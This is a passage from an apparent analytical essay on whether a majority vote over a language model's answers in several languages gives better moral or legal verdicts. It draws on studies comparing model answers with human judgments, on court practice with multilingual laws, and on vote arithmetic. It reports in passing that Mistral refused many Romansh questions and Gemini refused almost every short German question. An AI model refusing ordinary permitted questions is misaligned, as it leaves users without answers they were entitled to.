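The differences between the models' German and French answers didn't detectably follow the opinions of Swiss voters. The gap between the answers had a slightly negative correlation with the gap between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons (−0.23), which could be chance. One could defend the differences if they followed voters' opinions, since these cantons often vote differently.

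A majority vote can change little for models whose verdicts rarely differ between languages. If a model's verdicts match in every language on a share s of questions, the vote can change at most 1 − s of the verdicts that any one user gets, so their accuracy can't rise or fall by more than 1 − s, whatever the reference answers are. For GPT-5.4 the limit is one proposal in 48, or 2.1 percentage points, and the vote requires four answers instead of one.

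Repeated runs in a single language show the same pattern. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports that a vote over four runs on the Japanese bar exam scored 3 to 22 points higher than the average run, with the smallest gains for systems whose runs already agreed. The pass mark on the 2025 exam was 81 points, so the larger gains could decide whether a system passes.

Voting could make much more difference for Mistral and Llama. Llama said yes to 94% of the proposals in Italian, far more than in the other three languages, so a majority vote would usually overrule the extra Italian approvals. But Grok said no to at least 83% of the proposals in every language, so its majority answers would be nearly as negative as its single answers.

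### What the Romansh refusals do to the count

In Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, Mistral answered only about 28 of the 48 proposals, with roughly 23 yes and five no, and refused the rest. In German, it said yes to only eight of the 48. Mistral can therefore have given the same answer in all four languages on at most 13 proposals (27%), eight with yes and five with no. Since 24 proposals were counted as matching, at least 11 of them must have involved a refusal that was left out of the comparison.

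Mistral says yes most often in Romansh, so dropping its refusals in that language from a vote, or counting them as "no", will tend to push the result towards rejecting the proposal.

A vote would at least give Romansh speakers an answer where the model had refused one. Whether that is welcome depends on why the model refused. Gemini refused almost every short question in German but only 54% of those in Romansh. A vote that ignored refusals would often give German speakers an answer that Gemini had refused to give in German, and on some proposals a single language might decide the vote.

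### How courts handle several versions of one law

Courts have long had to deal with laws that exist in several languages, and they don't settle differences by counting versions. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) presumes that a treaty's terms mean the same thing in each authentic text. If a comparison reveals a difference that the ordinary rules of interpretation don't remove, the reader must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, in light of the treaty's object and purpose. (The treaty itself can provide that one text prevails.)

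The Court of Justice of the European Union takes a similar approach to EU law. In *Bouchereau* (1977), it held that when language versions diverge, a court must interpret the provision by its purpose and the general scheme of the rules it belongs to. In *EMU Tabac* (1998), British smokers had bought tobacco in Luxembourg through an agent and wanted to pay only Luxembourg's duty. The Danish and Greek versions of the directive made it especially clear that buyers had to transport the goods themselves. The smokers' side wanted those two versions disregarded, but the Court refused, holding that all versions carry the same weight in principle, however many people speak the language.

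Giving each language version equal weight resembles a plain vote, but two clear versions out of many helped decide the case. A judge may follow a minority of versions because their reading fits the law's purpose better, even when most versions support another. A multilingual vote can't do this because it counts only the final verdicts and ignores the reasoning behind them. The versions a judge compares are also all official law, whereas a model's Hindi translation of a Swiss lease has no legal standing. A verdict that rests on a mistranslation deserves no weight.

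## Comparison with human moral judgments, and what a majority of languages stands for

Courts can compare official texts, and bar exams have answer keys. For a question like the one about the daughter's lie, the nearest substitute is a record of people's opinions, which differ.

Suppose 70% of a group call a particular lie acceptable and 30% call it wrong. A system that always answers "acceptable" agrees with 70% of them. One that answers "acceptable" 70% of the time reproduces the group's division but agrees with a randomly chosen member only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). So "accuracy" can mean matching the most common view or matching the spread of views, and a majority vote can improve one while harming the other. If a model answers "acceptable" 70% of the time in each of five languages, independently, the vote returns "acceptable" 83.7% of the time, which is closer to the most common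 view but further from the group's 70/30 split.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the distribution of models' answers with 51,776 human judgments on 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they acted wrongly. Models were asked about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. Their answers were distributed much like people's when people nearly all agreed. When people split about evenly, the share of "acceptable" answers from GPT models was off by about 34 percentage points on average, for example 84% where half the people said "acceptable". A panel that pooled several models' answers was off by about 30 points. A count of model answers is therefore a poor guide to how people split on the questions they disagree about most.

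Matching verdicts can also rest on different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues had people and models judge 500 English items. They compared the models with the majority of three annotators, which they treated as a convenient reference point, not as moral truth. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched that majority on 88% to 89% of items.

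For one set of items, each person or model that called an act wrong also chose the reasons for that verdict from a list of ten principles, such as harm and honesty. The models agreed with one another about reasons much more than people did: the average overlap (the number of principles both judges chose, divided by the number at least one chose) was 0.69 between two of these three models, 0.42 between two people, and 0.35 between a person and a model.

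### Labels from speakers of each language

Many multilingual moral tests use labels that originated in English. *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* builds on one such collection, ETHICS. GPT-4's score of 86.7% in Vietnamese measures how often its Vietnamese verdicts matched those English labels. If most Vietnamese speakers rejected a label, a verdict that agreed with them would count as a mistake. The test left out contested scenarios, which reduces this problem but also removes the questions on which cultures are most likely to differ.

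For their test UniMoral, Kumar and Jurgens (2025, *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*) collected separate labels from speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Each language had 488 dilemmas, and for each dilemma three people said which of two actions they would take.

Only the labels came from native speakers. A model wrote or reworded the dilemmas in English, a translation program produced the versions in the other five languages, and people checked them. Poor translations could have misled the models or the annotators, so translation could still explain some of the models' low Hindi scores, contrary to what Farid and colleagues argue.

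Three people are also too few to show reliably which action is more popular when opinion is divided. If 60% of Hindi speakers prefer one action, a majority of three will choose the other one 35% of the time. A model that always picked the more popular action would then score only 65%. People also wouldn't always take the action they think is right.

Native labels make it possible to check whether a model's choices in a language follow the values of that language's speakers. UniMoral's annotators filled in a questionnaire about values such as care, fairness and authority, and Farid and colleagues tested whether the answers predicted the models' choices. None of the values predicted the choices in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi, and care didn't predict them in any of the six languages. With three annotators per dilemma, the test could have missed weak relationships.

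The models' reasoning also didn't closely match people's. Hindi was the only language in which Qwen3.5-27B reasoned mainly from duty, but among UniMoral's annotators, Russian speakers leaned towards duty, while Hindi speakers gave high ratings to good character and people's rights.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) makes the comparison that uses the most human data. The data come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Jin and colleagues used the data from the 130 countries with at least 100 participants. They gave 460 such dilemmas to 19 models in each of 107 languages, using Google Translate and listing the two options in both orders.

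They summarised each set of choices as six shares: how often the choice spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. If hᵢ is the human share and mᵢ the model's share on dimension i, the misalignment is

M = √[Σᵢ (hᵢ − mᵢ)²]

The score runs from 0 for a perfect match to √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, had an average score below 0.6 across languages weighted by number of speakers. A score of 0.6 is equivalent to a gap of about 24 percentage points on every dimension.

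GPT-4o mini was the furthest from human choices, mainly because it tended to choose the same way every time, while people were divided. A majority vote makes any model's answers more uniform, so it could increase misalignment by this measure even while returning the more popular choice more often.

Most models did no worse in languages with fewer speakers. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the three best, scored 0.37 in Luxembourgish, 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. These results don't support giving English extra weight on the grounds that a model does better at mathematics in English.

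Jin and colleagues stress that the human choices describe what participants preferred and don't prescribe what a system should do. To get a perfect score, a model would have to copy any preference people showed for executives over homeless people. The human answers are also grouped by country and the models' answers by language, so any comparison depends on how the researchers matched countries to languages.

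### Values surveys

*Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) used 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Each asks how far an action, such as cheating on taxes, divorce or euthanasia, can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o mini answered each question ten times in each survey language. For countries with several languages, the paper weighted the model's answers by the share of questionnaires in each language. The weights for Switzerland were 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian.

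The model's answers varied substantially between languages but didn't preserve the moral differences between countries. They matched English-speaking and Western European countries best. Differences between rich Western democracies and the rest of the world were smaller in the model's answers than in human judgments, while differences within each group were about the same or slightly larger.

The model condemned tax cheating, bribery, fare dodging and false benefit claims almost uniformly in every language, and more strictly than most populations did. People in nearly every country strongly opposed political violence, but the model's answers on it varied more than theirs. A majority vote on political violence would therefore settle differences between the model's answers in different languages that mostly don't exist between the speakers of those languages.

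This comparison used one small, older model and a short list of questions. Some mismatch was also unavoidable because many countries share a language. The same Arabic answers stood for Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia, so no model could have matched all seven unless people in those countries agreed with one another.

A model's answer in Hindi therefore may not match what Hindi speakers think, and a vote across languages doesn't measure what different cultures think. The Swiss votes suggested this too, since differences between models' German and French answers didn't detectably follow differences between the cantons.

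### Language without cultural cues

Changing the language may not widen the range of answers much. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* that language "completely on its own" did not increase diversity in preliminary experiments, though they give no figures. This is hard to reconcile with Vicario and colleagues' finding that asking the survey question in another language was enough to change GPT-4o mini's ratings, although a small change on a ten-point scale often won't turn "agree" into "disagree".

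The paper's main experiments added cultural cues. Models gave three answers to each disputed statement about social norms, such as "It's wrong to keep your health a secret". The table, calculated from the paper's diversity scores, shows how often GPT-4o's three answers were split between agreeing and disagreeing.

| Prompts | Statements with a split |
|---|---|
| Three English wordings | about 8% |
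| English, with a cue such as "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant" | about 18% |
| The same cue, in English, Chinese and Japanese | about 22% |
| English, with a name, birthplace and favourite food added | about 25% |
| The same details, in the three languages | about 25% |

With detailed cues, translation added almost nothing to GPT-4o's diversity score but nearly doubled GPT-4o mini's. A multilingual vote could add such cues to get more varied verdicts, but each verdict would then reflect the model's idea of, say, a person born in Beijing, which may be a stereotype.

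Even the most varied prompts produced far less disagreement than people would. The researchers kept only statements that between 25% and 75% of human annotators agreed with. If a share p of people agree with a statement, three people chosen at random will split with probability 3p(1 − p), which is at least 56% for all of these statements. GPT-4o's answers split on only about a quarter of them. Agreement among all the languages in a vote is therefore weak evidence that people agree.

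*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) found a similar narrowing in an open-ended task. People and models read summaries of 14 novels in 14 languages and wrote the moral of each story. The prompts told the models to answer as a native speaker from a particular country, but nearly all the models' morals were more alike across languages than people's were. Prompting GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in each language didn't close the gap.

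The human morals also suggest a limit to what any set of languages could represent. Morals written by two people in different languages had an average similarity in meaning of 0.42, and those written by two people in the same language averaged only 0.011 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the variety was between individuals, so one answer per language would miss most of it, even if a real person wrote each answer.

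### The case for the vote

These results undermine the idea that a majority of languages represents a majority of people, but they strengthen another argument for voting. A model's Hindi verdicts often don't reflect what Hindi speakers believe, so the difference between its Hindi and English verdicts looks more like an accident of training, and there is little reason for it to determine whether a user is told "acceptable" or "wrong". If the Hindi verdicts did reflect those beliefs, overruling them would exclude a view that people actually hold.

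Translating every question into English would also stop the verdict from depending on the language in which the question was asked, and for much less money. A supporter of the vote can reply that the English verdict would then settle every case, including those where it alone differs from the rest. That reply is good only when the model's mistakes in English don't also appear in the other languages.

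A vote over a fixed set of languages also treats users the same way whatever language they write in. People in different societies may need different answers. Whether the daughter's lie is a betrayal or a kindness, for example, may depend on whether her family expects frankness with the dying. But a user's language is a poor guide to such expectations, since a Spanish speaker may live in Madrid, Lima or Chicago. It's better to state the family's expectations in the question and include them in every translation, just as a legal question should name the governing law.

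Finally, asking in several languages exposes disagreement among the model's answers. Someone who asks only in English and gets "acceptable" has no sign that the same model would have said "wrong" in Chinese. The split shows that the verdict is fragile, but it doesn't measure how many people would disagree.

### Who chooses the languages

The choice of languages can change the majority answer. Suppose the model also calls the daughter's lie "acceptable" in Portuguese and Italian and "wrong" in Bengali and Urdu. A list that includes only the first pair could produce a different majority from one that includes only the second, and someone could defend either list.

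| Languages | Possible reason | Acceptable | Wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Spanish, Chinese, Hindi, Swahili | Covers several continents | 2 | 3 | wrong |
| The same, with Portuguese instead of Swahili | Drops the language with the least training text | 3 | 2 | acceptable |
| The original five, plus Portuguese and Italian | Adds languages the model handles well | 4 | 3 | acceptable |
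| Those seven, plus Bengali and Urdu | Adds languages with many speakers | 4 | 5 | wrong |

The model's verdict in each language never changes, but the result reverses twice.

Weighting languages by their number of speakers, as Jin and colleagues did for their overall scores, involves a similar choice, although it sounds more neutral. If a model answers "acceptable" in English and Spanish but "wrong" in Mandarin Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, "acceptable" wins by about 2.1 billion speakers to 1.9 billion. If only native speakers are counted, "wrong" wins by about 1.3 billion to 0.9 billion.

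No list of languages is neutral, so the best reply is to make the choice open and hard to manipulate. An organisation can fix and publish its languages before it sees any verdicts, then check whether the majority verdict stays the same when each language is removed in turn. A split of four to one or wider always passes this check. The daughter's case fails it, because removing Chinese, Hindi or Swahili leaves a tie.

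### Counting one view several times

Portuguese, Italian and Spanish are closely related, so three votes for "acceptable" from them might be one view counted three times. The evidence doesn't support correcting for this by allowing only one language per family. Vicario and colleagues grouped languages by the similarity of the model's answers, and the groups didn't clearly follow language families. When Jin and colleagues did the same for Llama 3.1 70B, English, Finnish and Chinese fell into one group and German, Italian and Ukrainian into another.

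A better remedy is to group languages by how often the model's verdicts in them match, and give each group one vote. If its Portuguese and Italian verdicts nearly always match its Spanish ones, the seven-language list has only five independent votes, and "wrong" wins by three to two. But verdicts can also match because they are all correct, and merging them would then discard good evidence. Checking whether the languages also share mistakes can help distinguish these cases, but it requires reference answers. Without those, a team can at least count the votes both ways and see whether the result changes.

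### One verdict for a divided question

A majority verdict can make a disputed question look settled. If half of all people think the daughter did wrong, answering only "wrong" misleads the user, no matter how many languages the model gave that answer in.

The simplest solution is to report the split with the verdict. The reply could state that the model called the lie wrong in three languages and acceptable in two, and that this is not a survey of the people who speak them. Without that warning, a user might reasonably take "three out of five languages" to mean three out of five cultures. The reply should also give the main reason on each side, because a count can't show whether "wrong" rests on honesty in one language and respect for the father in another. Even when every language agrees, the system shouldn't describe the question as uncontroversial.

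A legal-aid office has to accept or turn down a tenant's claim even when the model's answers differ between languages. It could act on a clear majority and pass close votes to a lawyer. Using the vote to decide which claims need human attention doesn't require believing that a majority of languages has moral or legal authority.

Even a perfect poll of humanity wouldn't have that authority, since a majority can be wrong about what is right. A defender of the vote can accept this and still value voting as a consistent way to reach a decision, as a committee might vote without assuming the winning side must be correct. But a committee's members can hear one another's arguments and change their minds before they vote, while a multilingual vote only counts answers the model gave separately.
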